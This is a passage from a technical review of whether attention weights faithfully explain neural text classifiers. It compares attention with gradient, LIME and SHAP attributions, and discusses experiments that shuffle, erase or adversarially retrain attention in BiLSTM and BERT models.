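$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two top-ten lists that share five words have an index of 5/15, or 0.33.

Kendall's tau and Pearson's correlation can both mislead. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) gives the example "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". Two methods both give *great* by far the highest score, and give the other six words scores between 0.01 and 0.06 in opposite orders. A reader would see the same explanation twice, but tau is −0.43. Jukić and colleagues prefer Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores rather than their ranks and is 0.99 here. But one word with a very large score can dominate Pearson's correlation and hide disagreement about the others.

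In this example, the Jaccard index is 1 for the top word, 0.14 for the top four words and 1 for all seven, because both lists then contain every word in the sentence. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) reports that agreement in real data also generally rises as $k$ approaches the length of the sentence. A Jaccard index is therefore hard to interpret without knowing $k$ and the length of the text.

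### Attention compared with gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace calculated the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of attention weights with gradient scores and with leave-one-out scores on seven classification datasets. The table gives a range where tau differed between the two classes.

| Texts | Average tokens | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
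| Film-review sentences | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Tweets on drug side effects | 20 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 |
| Posts on baseball or hockey | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| World or business news | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Hospital summaries, diabetes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
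| Hospital summaries, anemia | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |

With the BiLSTM, attention and gradients put about 68% of the token pairs in an IMDb review in the same order. The figure varied little between reviews (tau had a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.08), so it was not due to a few unusual texts. For the "waste of time" review, tau was 0.29. Nearly all the IMDb correlations were statistically significant, compared with under 60% for single sentences, mainly because the reviews are longer. A review of 179 tokens has 15,931 pairs, enough to make even a weak correlation statistically significant.

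The averaging encoder has no BiLSTM, so it does not mix information between tokens. Agreement is much higher with this encoder, which suggests, as Jain and Wallace also suspect, that the mixing in the BiLSTM lowers agreement.

Part of the contrast follows from how they calculated the gradients, though. They held the attention weights fixed, and their score amounts to the size of gradient times input. Write $\mathbf{x}_t$ for the vector of word $t$ and $J_{s,t}$ for the matrix that describes how the encoder's vector at position $s$ responds to a change in it. Apart from a factor that is the same for every token, the scores are

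$$\text{averaging: } \alpha_t\,\big|\boldsymbol\theta\cdot J_{t,t}\,\mathbf{x}_t\big| \qquad\qquad \text{BiLSTM: } \Big|\sum_s \alpha_s\,\boldsymbol\theta\cdot J_{s,t}\,\mathbf{x}_t\Big|$$

In the averaging classifier, the gradient score contains the token's own attention weight as a factor, so some agreement is built in. In the BiLSTM, the score adds up contributions from every position the word has influenced, and the word's own weight is only one of many. The contrast is good evidence that mixing breaks the link between a weight and its word, but weaker evidence that attention explains the simple classifier well. The three-token classifier doesn't mix its tokens either, yet by this calculation its gradient scores are 0 for *film*, 0.6 for *wonderful* and 0.2 for *dull*, which gives a tau of −0.33 with attention.

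If mixing is the cause, a classifier trained to mix less should show more agreement. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) describes an LSTM trained to keep its vectors different from one another. The Pearson correlation between its attention weights and gradients was on average 65% higher than for an ordinary LSTM. Jukić and colleagues trained a BiLSTM with a penalty for moving the vector at each position away from the vector of its own word. Even with attention excluded, the average tau between methods on IMDb rose from 0.47 to 0.60, generally with little loss of accuracy. Mixing apparently makes it harder for any method to attribute a prediction to individual words. However, the more consistent explanations are of the retrained classifier, so they don't help explain the original.

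*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the comparison on hospital notes averaging roughly 2,600 to 3,900 tokens. The classifiers predicted outcomes such as readmission, death within a year and complications after knee or hip surgery. Tau between attention and gradients was 0.24 to 0.49 with an LSTM and 0.55 to 0.89 with an encoder that processes each token separately.

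On the clinical tasks, adding attention to the LSTM improved its predictions substantially, yet attention agreed only weakly with the gradients. For predicting death within a year, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) rose from 0.74 to 0.83. These results weaken the objection that attention explains little in text classification because the classifier hardly needs it, but they don't rule it out. The LSTM used for comparison had no attention layer, so some of the gain may have come from averaging over all positions, regardless of the weights.

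### Whether the other methods agree with one another

A low tau between attention and gradients is evidence against attention only if better methods would have agreed more closely. Jain and Wallace therefore compared gradients with leave-one-out. On average, tau between these two was more than 0.2 higher than between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than between attention and gradients. The only exception was a dataset of sentence pairs.

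"Attention is not Explanation" reports that gradients and leave-one-out scores agree with each other more than either agrees with attention. The paper uses this result to answer the complaint that unimportant words, ranked more or less at random, lower Kendall's tau. Such noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and it should affect the averaging encoder too. This is a good answer to the complaint, but gradients and leave-one-out are similar by design, since both measure how the output responds to a change in a word. They would be expected to agree even if both missed something that attention captured. The comparison does show that attention is a poor substitute for either score for measuring how the output depends on each word.

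Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, extended the test to newer methods and to DistilBERT, a lighter version of BERT. For DistilBERT they used attention rollout. Besides LIME and integrated gradients, they included DeepLIFT, which compares the activations inside the model with those for a baseline text, and two estimates of SHAP values that need access to the model: Grad-SHAP, based on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP, based on DeepLIFT. The average values of tau on IMDb were:

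| Methods compared | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.86 | 0.48 |

The table's results for the BiLSTM support Jain and Wallace. Attention agrees poorly with the other methods, while even LIME, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs, agrees well with integrated gradients. However, Neely and colleagues do not state whether they ignored the signs of the scores when ranking. If they kept the signs, attention would have agreed less with the other methods simply because its weights are never negative.

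The defence fails for DistilBERT, where only two pairs of methods, those built on each other, still agree moderately. Without those pairs, the five methods other than attention rollout have an average tau of 0.11 with one another on IMDb, while rollout averages 0.19 with them. By the standard that counted against attention in the BiLSTM, rollout would be the most trustworthy method here. The earlier version of the study, *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), reports the same pattern for all five datasets together. The newer methods had an average tau with one another of 0.35 for the BiLSTM but 0.09 for DistilBERT, while their average with attention was 0.18 for the BiLSTM and 0.16 for DistilBERT.

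Measured agreement between explanation methods is higher with Pearson's correlation than with Kendall's tau, but still low. Jukić and colleagues obtained a tau of 0.13 and a Pearson correlation of 0.27 for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on DistilBERT and IMDb.

An agreement figure reflects the particular trained model and implementation as much as the two methods being compared. Between the two versions of their study, Neely and colleagues replaced their own implementation of LIME, which used 250 altered copies per text, with one from the Captum library that used 1,000. For the BiLSTM, LIME's tau with integrated gradients rose from 0.25 to 0.65 on IMDb and fell from 0.62 to 0.50 on single sentences. Jukić and colleagues used the same BiLSTM design and library but trained their own models. Their tau for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on IMDb was 0.28, compared with 0.73 in Neely and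 colleagues' study.

Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, compared the top-ranked words, rather than the full rankings, from LIME, SHAP and each model's built-in scores. The texts were restaurant reviews, film-review sentences, and genuine and fake hotel reviews. The built-in scores were attention weights for an LSTM and BERT, and coefficients for a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up a contribution from each word. They expected LIME to agree more with SHAP than with the built-in scores, because LIME and SHAP both assume that contributions add up, but which pair agreed more depended on the task and the model. Agreement was usually lowest for the neural networks, and for the LSTM it was especially low between LIME and SHAP. Almost all pairs agreed more than random choices of words would.

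They also expected the methods to agree more on the very top words, which would have made the disagreement harmless for most readers, but they found no consistent trend from the top word to the top ten. They list each method's ten most important words for one restaurant review. For the LSTM, attention and LIME share five words, including *fresh* and *favorite*. For BERT, they share only one, *enough*, and the attention list includes a full stop. Even for the linear SVM, which has no attention and no encoder that mixes words, LIME's list shares only five words with the list based on the coefficients.

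### The 2026 study of medical abstracts

Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues compared five methods on DeBERTa-v3, a more recent relative of BERT with about 400 million parameters. They did not fine-tune it on medical texts. The model instead judged how well an abstract supported descriptions of five disease categories, such as "cardiovascular disorder affecting the heart or blood vessels". For each method they took the 20 tokens with the largest scores, ignoring signs, and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of methods:

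| | LIME | Occlusion | Gradient times input | Attention times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| LIME | | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Occlusion | | | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | | | | 0.30 |

The values only partly support their conclusion that methods agree most within their own family. The two highest values fit it: 0.31 for SHAP and LIME, the two model-agnostic methods, and 0.30 for the two gradient-based methods. The lowest value, for SHAP and attention times gradient, also fits. But occlusion, which is perturbation-based like SHAP and LIME, agrees more with both gradient-based methods than with SHAP or LIME. LIME also agrees slightly more with attention times gradient than with occlusion. Agreement averages 0.27 across the three pairs of perturbation-based methods and 0.26 across the six pairs that combine a perturbation-based method with a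 gradient-based one.

The differences are also too small to be reliable with so little data. The researchers classified 5,000 abstracts, but each value in the table is an average over only five, one per category. SHAP agreed more with LIME than with attention times gradient on three of the five, equally on one and less on one. Without the cardiovascular abstract, SHAP's average agreement with LIME falls from 0.31 to 0.26 and its agreement with attention times gradient rises from 0.19 to 0.20, which halves the gap from 0.12 to 0.06.

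The sets can't have contained 20 different tokens each, either. Two such sets have an index of 0.48 if they share 13 tokens and 0.54 if they share 14, but the study's highest value is 0.529, which fits 9 shared tokens out of 17 distinct tokens across both sets. The study probably counted repeated words only once, so the sets were smaller and may have differed in size.

Random variation may account for much of the remaining disagreement. Yang and colleagues found that two runs of Kernel SHAP with 2,000 samples shared about half of their top five tokens, which is equivalent to a Jaccard index of roughly 0.32. They used a different classifier and a shorter list, but their result means that SHAP may agree with LIME about as well as with a second run of itself. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues used only one random seed, so their data cannot separate noise from a real difference between methods.

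Their other main claim is that agreement is higher in categories where the model is more accurate. The model recognized 75% to 86% of the abstracts in the four specific categories, where the average index was 0.24 to 0.33. It recognized only 6% of those on general conditions, where the index was 0.17. They suggest using low agreement as a warning sign for unreliable predictions, but a low index is not yet a dependable sign of a wrong prediction. Their evidence is one abstract on general conditions, which the model classified correctly. Jukić and colleagues, who used whole test sets and five training runs, found the opposite tendency, with lower agreement on texts that the classifier had learned easily than on ambiguous ones. Lai and colleagues found that two models did not reliably share more of their important words when they agreed on the label.

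### What agreement can establish

Jukić and colleagues argue that a trained model can have only one importance ranking for a decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. Neely and colleagues doubt that such a ranking exists. They suggest that a ranking captures only a narrow part of what a model does, so several may be equally valid.

The three-token classifier supports Neely and colleagues' argument. Leave-one-out and the Shapley values are both exact there, yet the tau between their rankings is only 0.33. They differ because leave-one-out measures the effect of removing a word from the complete text, while the Shapley value measures the word's average effect over all partial texts. Both rankings are computed correctly, although at most one can be the true ranking by importance, if there is one.

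Disagreement is more informative when two methods are supposed to estimate the same quantity. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate SHAP values, so a tau of 0.11 between them for DistilBERT suggests that at least one approximates them badly, though it doesn't show which. The same reasoning applies to two runs of LIME with different seeds. Neely and colleagues found that attention flow agreed poorly with both SHAP estimates, but this is expected and doesn't suggest a bad approximation, because attention flow is a Shapley value only for an amount of attention.

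High agreement does not prove faithfulness, because related methods can make the same errors. PLEX, for example, agrees closely with LIME and SHAP because its developers trained it to imitate them. Agreement between unrelated methods is stronger evidence. The best example is the agreement of 0.65 for the BiLSTM between LIME, which deletes words, and integrated gradients, which uses derivatives. In *Order in the Court*, Neely and colleagues consider it unlikely that such different methods would agree by making the same mistakes. However, LIME and integrated gradients both assign a single score to each word, so both would miss an effect that depends on a combination of words.

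In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object to using any attribution method as the standard for another, because this measures the methods' similarity, not their faithfulness. Jain and Wallace partly anticipated this objection. They did not present gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth, and they called the required strength of correlation subjective. The objection does not undermine their narrower conclusion that attention in a BiLSTM does not reliably rank words by their effect on the output. The figures for DistilBERT don't support a similar conclusion about attention in transformers, since the alternatives do no better there.

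Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using rank correlation to test attention, and instead try several methods and have people check which explanations match human intuition for the task. That replaces a doubtful test of faithfulness with a test of plausibility. If a classifier relied on numerals, for example, people would reject the correct explanation because it wouldn't match their intuition.

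## Experiments that change the attention weights

If a classifier called a review negative because its attention was on the word *waste*, moving that attention to other words should change the result. Researchers can test this on a trained classifier by running the encoder as usual, replacing the attention weights, and letting the output layer finish the calculation. This avoids the main weakness of agreement studies, which is that they need a second explanation method as the standard.

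In the three-token classifier, there are six ways to assign the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the tokens. The original assignment gives a score of 0.4, and the others give 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.8 and −0.1. Every shuffle changes the score, but only the one that gives −0.1 changes the label. The scores vary this much because the tokens' values (0, +2 and −1) are far apart. If all three values were equal, changing the weights would not affect the score, since the weights always sum to 1.

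### Shuffled weights and deliberately different weights

Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, kept the encoder's vectors the same, and recorded the median change in the output. For the "waste of time" review, which the classifier had scored 0.01, the median change was 0.006. The change was also small for many other texts, including some where one token held most of the attention and a heatmap therefore highlights a single word most clearly.

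They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the output almost unchanged:

$$\max_{\tilde{\boldsymbol\alpha}}\;\text{JSD}(\tilde{\boldsymbol\alpha},\boldsymbol\alpha)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \big|\hat y(\tilde{\boldsymbol\alpha})-\hat y(\boldsymbol\alpha)\big|\le 0.01$$

$\boldsymbol\alpha$ stands for the original weights, $\tilde{\boldsymbol\alpha}$ for the replacements and $\hat y$ for the output. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the distance between two sets of weights. It is 0 if they are identical and reaches its maximum of 0.69 if no token has weight in both sets. In the three-token text, the most distant weights that keep the score at exactly 0.4 are 0, 0.47 and 0.53, with a JSD of 0.22. A long review allows much larger distances, and Jain and Wallace often came close to the maximum. The search was only slightly harder when the original weights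 had a high peak.

The clearest exception was recognizing diabetes in hospital summaries. When the classifier had found diabetes, shuffling the weights changed its output a great deal, and the search found only weights similar to the original ones. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words are almost conclusive evidence of diabetes, so the prediction changes if they receive little attention. Summaries without such words behaved like the other datasets. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports the same exception, with every change to the weights reducing the F1 score to 0. F1 combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct, and it is 0 only if the classifier finds no true cases.

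### Erasing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set selected weights to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1. Without rescaling, the weighted average would shrink, giving the output layer inputs unlike those it was trained on. They also tested a weaker claim than Jain and Wallace did, that the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words.

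Their classifiers assigned star ratings to reviews or topics to questions, with five or ten possible labels. Some had a single attention layer over all the words. Others were hierarchical, with one attention layer over the words of each sentence and a final one over the sentences. The encoder was recurrent (reading the whole text), convolutional (reading only two neighbours on either side of each word) or absent. Training these six designs on each of four datasets produced 24 models, 16 of which had an encoder.

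In the hierarchical models with a recurrent encoder, erasing the sentence with the most attention nearly always changed the output more than erasing a random one. But erasing that sentence changed the label in only about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, even though these models usually weigh ten sentences or fewer. Part of the reason is that several sentences may each be enough for the label, so the label stays the same when only one is erased. Duplicate words cause the same problem for leave-one-out.

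To get around this, Serrano and Smith erased items in ranked order, starting from the top, and counted how many erasures it took to change the label. A good ranking should take few. They compared the attention ranking with a random one and with a ranking by the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each attention weight. In the three-token classifier, *film* ranks first by attention, but erasing it raises the score to 0.80, and the label changes only after *wonderful* is erased too. *Wonderful* ranks first by gradient, and erasing it alone lowers the score to −0.29.

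The gradient ranking found a smaller label-changing set than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts in 10 of the 16 models with encoders. In all 16, it found the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention often needed slightly fewer erasures than the gradient alone. The attention ranking beat the random ranking in many cases, so the weights contain some information about importance.

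Some of the gradient's advantage comes from having a sign, which attention weights lack. Erasing a token that counts against the label, such as *film*, only makes the model more confident in that label, and an attention ranking cannot exclude such tokens. The comparison is therefore uneven, but that does not justify using the heatmap as an explanation, because it lacks signs too.

In models with a recurrent encoder and one attention layer over hundreds of words, the predicted label often stayed the same until a large share of the attention weights had been removed. The label changed much sooner with a convolutional encoder, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention also ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that the recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few words over many positions.

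Suppose the three-token classifier had an encoder that replaced each token's value with the average of its own value and the mean value of the text. The values become 0.17 for *film*, 1.17 for *wonderful* and −0.33 for *dull*, and the score is 0.37. Erasing the weight of *wonderful* leaves a score of 0.02, which is still positive because the encoder has mixed part of the word's value into the other two positions. Deleting *wonderful* before the encoder runs removes that contribution too, and the score falls to −0.39. Erasing the weight would therefore suggest that the label does not depend on *wonderful*, even though deleting the word makes the label negative.

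### The reply: weights belong to a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's finding that attention correlates poorly with other scores, but they object to the experiments with replaced weights. The layer that computes a classifier's attention weights is trained together with the encoder and the output layer. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights for each text separately, without using this layer, so they did not show that any trained model would produce such weights. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) adds that it may be impossible to produce the replacement weights by changing the input. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that these weights may be unlikely under the attention layer.

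The other objection is that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. A binary classifier's single output constrains the weights so little that alternative weights are unsurprising. Jain and Wallace anticipated this objection and argued that if a decision has several good explanations, the model should highlight all of them.

The first objection is strong against the claim that the replacement weights are an equally good explanation, because a heatmap that peaks at *was* does not describe how the classifier made any of its predictions. The objection is weaker against the finding that the output barely depends on where the attention goes. That finding is about the trained classifier, and it can be established using weights that the classifier would not produce itself.

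Wiegreffe and Pinter also ran four tests of their own. In the simplest, they trained classifiers with all attention weights fixed at the same value. F1 fell from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb, from 0.831 to 0.822 on film-review sentences and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, a dataset of world and business news. The losses were larger on the hospital summaries, from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anemia. They dropped AG News and the newsgroup dataset from their later tests, arguing that altered weights prove little about a task that does not need attention. By the same reasoning, a heatmap of attention weights explains little about classifiers trained on those two datasets.

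A classifier that can learn without attention may still depend on it once trained. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) fixed the attention weights at equal values. On IMDb, accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points when the weights were fixed during training, because the other layers had adapted to them, and by 6.3 points when they were fixed only afterwards.

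Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained the same classifier with eight random seeds to see how much the weights vary without manipulation. The weights varied surprisingly little on film-review sentences but widely on hospital summaries for patients without diabetes, so it is less remarkable that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for those summaries.

### Adversaries trained as whole models

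To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete classifiers to imitate the original's outputs while attending differently. For each text, the new model $a$ minimizes

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\boldsymbol\alpha_a\,\Vert\,\boldsymbol\alpha_b)$$

where $b$ is the original model. The total variation distance (TVD) measures how far apart the two outputs are, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is another measure of the distance between sets of weights. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes the weights apart. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this produces one set of parameters that has to work for all texts.

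The table gives the average distance (JSD) between the two models' attention weights, and the new model's F1. The original models had an F1 of 0.902 on IMDb and 0.775 on diabetes.

| Pressure to differ ($\lambda$) | IMDb: JSD | IMDb: F1 | Diabetes: JSD | Diabetes: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.906 | 0.10 | 0.779 |
| 0.0008 (IMDb), 0.0002 (diabetes) | 0.41 | 0.906 | 0.41 | 0.775 |
| 0.001 | 0.62 | 0.905 | 0.65 | 0.690 |
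| 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.885 | 0.69 | 0.643 |

On IMDb, a properly trained classifier can attend to almost entirely different positions and lose less than two points of F1, while an equally large change in attention on the diabetes dataset lowers F1 by 13 points. The stricter test therefore confirms both Jain and Wallace's main result and their exception. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* summarizes the experiment as showing that the weights cannot change significantly without affecting performance, but the IMDb result contradicts this.

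Wiegreffe and Pinter show that Jain and Wallace's search exaggerated how far attention weights can change without much effect on the output. When the weights differ from the originals by the same amount, the outputs change more if a whole model is trained to produce the new weights than if the weights are chosen separately for each text. In one positive review, "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's method put all the attention on one arbitrary word, while the trained model spread it over several.

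When the imitating model was not trained to differ from the original, it ended up with nearly the same attention weights. Ordinary training seems to favour certain positions, even though others would work as well.

### Weights as guides for a simpler network

The last test checks whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word separately, and forced it to average its word vectors using weights from outside the network. The table gives its F1 score with each set of weights.

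| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. The LSTM's weights can take context into account, for example by giving less weight to *good* after *not*. The simple network processes one word at a time, so its own weights cannot do this. The adversary's weights mostly worked poorly, except on the Anemia dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the adversary's weights were closer to the original there and that the dataset's labels are unbalanced.

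They take these results as evidence that ordinary attention captures something real about which words matter, and that an adversary cannot easily fake it. However, the adversary reached an F1 of 0.905 on IMDb as a complete classifier, while the simple network scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, which is worse than with equal weights. This is probably because the adversary's LSTM had carried the evidence to the positions it attended to, whereas the simple network received only the original words at those positions, which were of little use.

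*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) provides evidence for this. Wen and colleagues grouped the encoder's vectors by attention rank across a whole dataset and estimated how much information each group contained about the output. For a BiLSTM with the usual attention layer, the rank correlation between attention and information averaged 0.92. In adversaries trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, the correlation fell by no more than 0.09. The attention had moved to different positions, and so had the informative vectors. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this result links attention to the vectors entering the attention layer, not to the words of the text.

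Ordinary attention weights in a BiLSTM are therefore better than arbitrary ones, and on these datasets they tend to fall on words that are useful for the task. But a word can be useful for the task without having influenced a particular decision, so the weights' success as a guide is evidence about the dataset at least as much as about the classifier.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concede much of this, although the titles of the two papers suggest a sharper disagreement. They confirm that alternative weights exist for LSTM classifiers on some tasks, and say this should give pause to anyone who wants attention to provide the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. They argue that if an explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of others does not count against it, but people then have to judge whether it is plausible.

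### Single texts and pairs of texts

Vashishth and colleagues suspected that the results came from the choice of task. They shuffled the attention weights of trained recurrent classifiers and measured accuracy on tasks with one text and on tasks with two, such as a passage and a question about it.

| Task | Accuracy (%) | Change after shuffling (points) |
|---|---|---|
| World or business news | 96.4 | −0.9 |
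| IMDb film reviews | 90.7 | −5.1 |
| Yelp review ratings | 66.7 | −7.8 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 75.7 | −41.0 |
| Questions about news articles | 63.4 | −54.8 |
| Questions about very short stories | 96.1 | −67.8 |

Across all the designs and datasets they tried, the losses were 0.7 to 10.7 points for single texts and 28 to 69 points for pairs. Their explanation is that with a single text, attention works only as a gate on each vector, controlled by the text itself. They conclude that attention weights reflect the reasoning behind a prediction for pairs but not for single texts.

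Both halves of this conclusion go too far. A gate that let through only the word *waste* would explain a lot about a decision, and the loss of five to eight points on reviews shows that the weights there affect the output. The large losses for pairs follow from the model's design. The output layer receives only the weighted average of the first text's vectors, so the second text can influence the answer only through the weights. Shuffling them removes nearly all the information about the second text. In the sentence task, accuracy falls to about 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. The experiment proves that the model needs the weights for pairs, but a weight can still apply to a vector that combines information from several words.

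### Training classifiers whose weights matter

If similar vectors are the reason why the weights matter so little, training can make the vectors less similar. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* measures the similarity by the average cosine between each vector and the mean vector of the text:

$$\text{conicity}=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\cos\big(\mathbf h_t,\bar{\mathbf h}\big)$$

A conicity of 1 means that all vectors point in the same direction. LSTMs had conicities from 0.43 to 0.77, while random directions would give 0.02 to 0.30. Shuffling the attention weights has less effect when the vectors are more similar. In the mixed version of the three-token classifier, the values are half as far apart as in the original, so every shuffle has half the effect and none changes the label.

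One remedy adds conicity to the training loss. On IMDb, this lowered conicity from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy from 89.5% to 88.5%. Another remedy changes the LSTM to remove from each new vector its component in the average direction of the earlier ones. It worked about as well on IMDb but lowered accuracy by five points on the diabetes task. With either remedy, shuffling the weights changed the outputs significantly on most tasks, and far fewer top-ranked vectors had to be erased to change the label.

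The first remedy also moved attention towards useful words. On Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11% of the tokens. It received 28.6% of the attention in an ordinary LSTM, but only 3.1% after the new training. The researchers also trained a second network to extract short passages from which the classifier could predict almost as accurately as from the full text. On IMDb, the new training raised the share of attention on these passages from 47% to 76%. This is better evidence than the shuffling test because it concerns the words themselves, but the extracted passages are not known to be the correct explanation either.

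*Staying True to Your Word* instead trained classifiers to keep each vector close to its own word. The classifiers became more sensitive to shuffled or equal weights, with similar F1 scores. The paper treats this as only a partial solution, since a weight can affect the prediction without measuring how important the word at that position is.

Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, take almost the opposite approach. At each training step, they calculate the small change to the raw attention scores that would do the most damage, and train the classifier to withstand it:

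$$\mathbf r=\epsilon\,\frac{\mathbf g}{\lVert\mathbf g\rVert_2}$$

The vector $\mathbf g$ is the gradient of the training error with respect to the raw scores, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. A variant of this method gave the best predictions on nine of ten tasks, and its attention weights agreed more closely with gradients on all ten. Both kinds of training thus bring attention closer to gradients, although one makes a classifier more sensitive to altered attention and the other makes it less sensitive. The effects on sensitivity can differ because shuffling changes the weights drastically, while Kitada and Iyatomi's perturbations are small. Sensitivity to altered weights therefore cannot by itself measure faithfulness.

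Bibal and colleagues describe work in which forcing attention onto fewer tokens generally lowered the agreement between attention and other explanation methods. Concentrating attention this way does produce cleaner heatmaps.

### A single score for faithfulness

Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, turn the trained adversary into a score from 0 to 1, which they call AtteFa. They train one adversary that gives equal importance to imitating the outputs and to changing the weights, and then calculate

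$$\text{AtteFa}=\min\left(\frac{\text{TVD}/0.5}{\text{JSD}/0.693},\;1\right)$$

The two divisors are the largest values the distances can take, because the TVD here counts only one of the two label probabilities. A low score means the adversary changed the weights a lot and the outputs very little.

They first tried the score on artificial reviews of 50 to 100 tokens, made up of a chosen number of positive or negative words and the filler word *something*. They then tried it on real datasets. The simple encoder in the table processes each word separately.

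| Texts | LSTM | Simple encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 1 sentiment word | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| Artificial, 10 sentiment words | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| Artificial, sentiment words only | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| IMDb | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| World or business news | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Hospital summaries, diabetes | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Hospital summaries, anemia | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The contrast between the encoders in the first row is the most informative result because only one word in each text reveals the label, so a faithful explanation has to identify that word. With the LSTM, the adversary could shift attention away from that word and still predict correctly, because the encoder had copied the evidence to other positions. This was not possible with the simple encoder. The score also falls when many words would each justify the label, which is consistent with the diabetes exception.

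AtteFa has a serious flaw as a measure because it can give a better explanation a lower score. When the adversary cannot both change the attention weights and match the original predictions, it stops matching the predictions. With the simple encoder on IMDb, its F1 fell to 0.158. On artificial texts with balanced labels, such an adversary has a TVD of about 0.25, half the maximum, so the score depends on how far it can move the weights. For one sentiment word, the JSD reached only 0.39, apparently because the original classifier had left part of its weight on the filler, where the adversary puts all of its own. If the original had put all its weight on the sentiment word, its weights would have been a better explanation, but the JSD would have reached 0.69 and the score would have fallen to about 0.5.

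Amini and Kosseim also note that the method is limited to two labels and one attention head. With several heads, an adversary could swap the heads and appear to attend differently while doing the same computation.

### Transformers and language models

Nearly all of these experiments use a single attention layer on top of an encoder. Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled the attention weights of a fine-tuned BERT in more and more layers, which substantially reduced its accuracy even on single texts. In a BiLSTM, the encoder has processed the whole text before the attention layer is applied, so shuffling the weights only changes the final average. In BERT, tokens exchange information only through attention, so shuffling the weights in many layers destroys the vectors themselves. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that BERT needs its attention weights, but not that they explain its decisions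 better than a BiLSTM's weights do.

Serrano and Smith's method would also give misleading results for attention sinks in current language models. If the start marker receives 80% of a head's attention, erasing that weight and rescaling the others makes them five times as large. A head that was adding almost nothing would now add a lot, and the output could change considerably. The start marker would then look like an important reason for the label, although it contains no information about the text.

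*CVTA* (2026) applies their method to a model that predicts measurements over time, not text. Erasing the three variables with the most attention clearly increased the model's errors compared with erasing the three with the least, and the paper concludes that the weights are faithful. This test is easy to pass, because erasing a large weight usually changes an average more than erasing a small one. Serrano and Smith's models nearly always passed a similar test against random items, and only the comparison with gradients showed that the attention ranking was weak.

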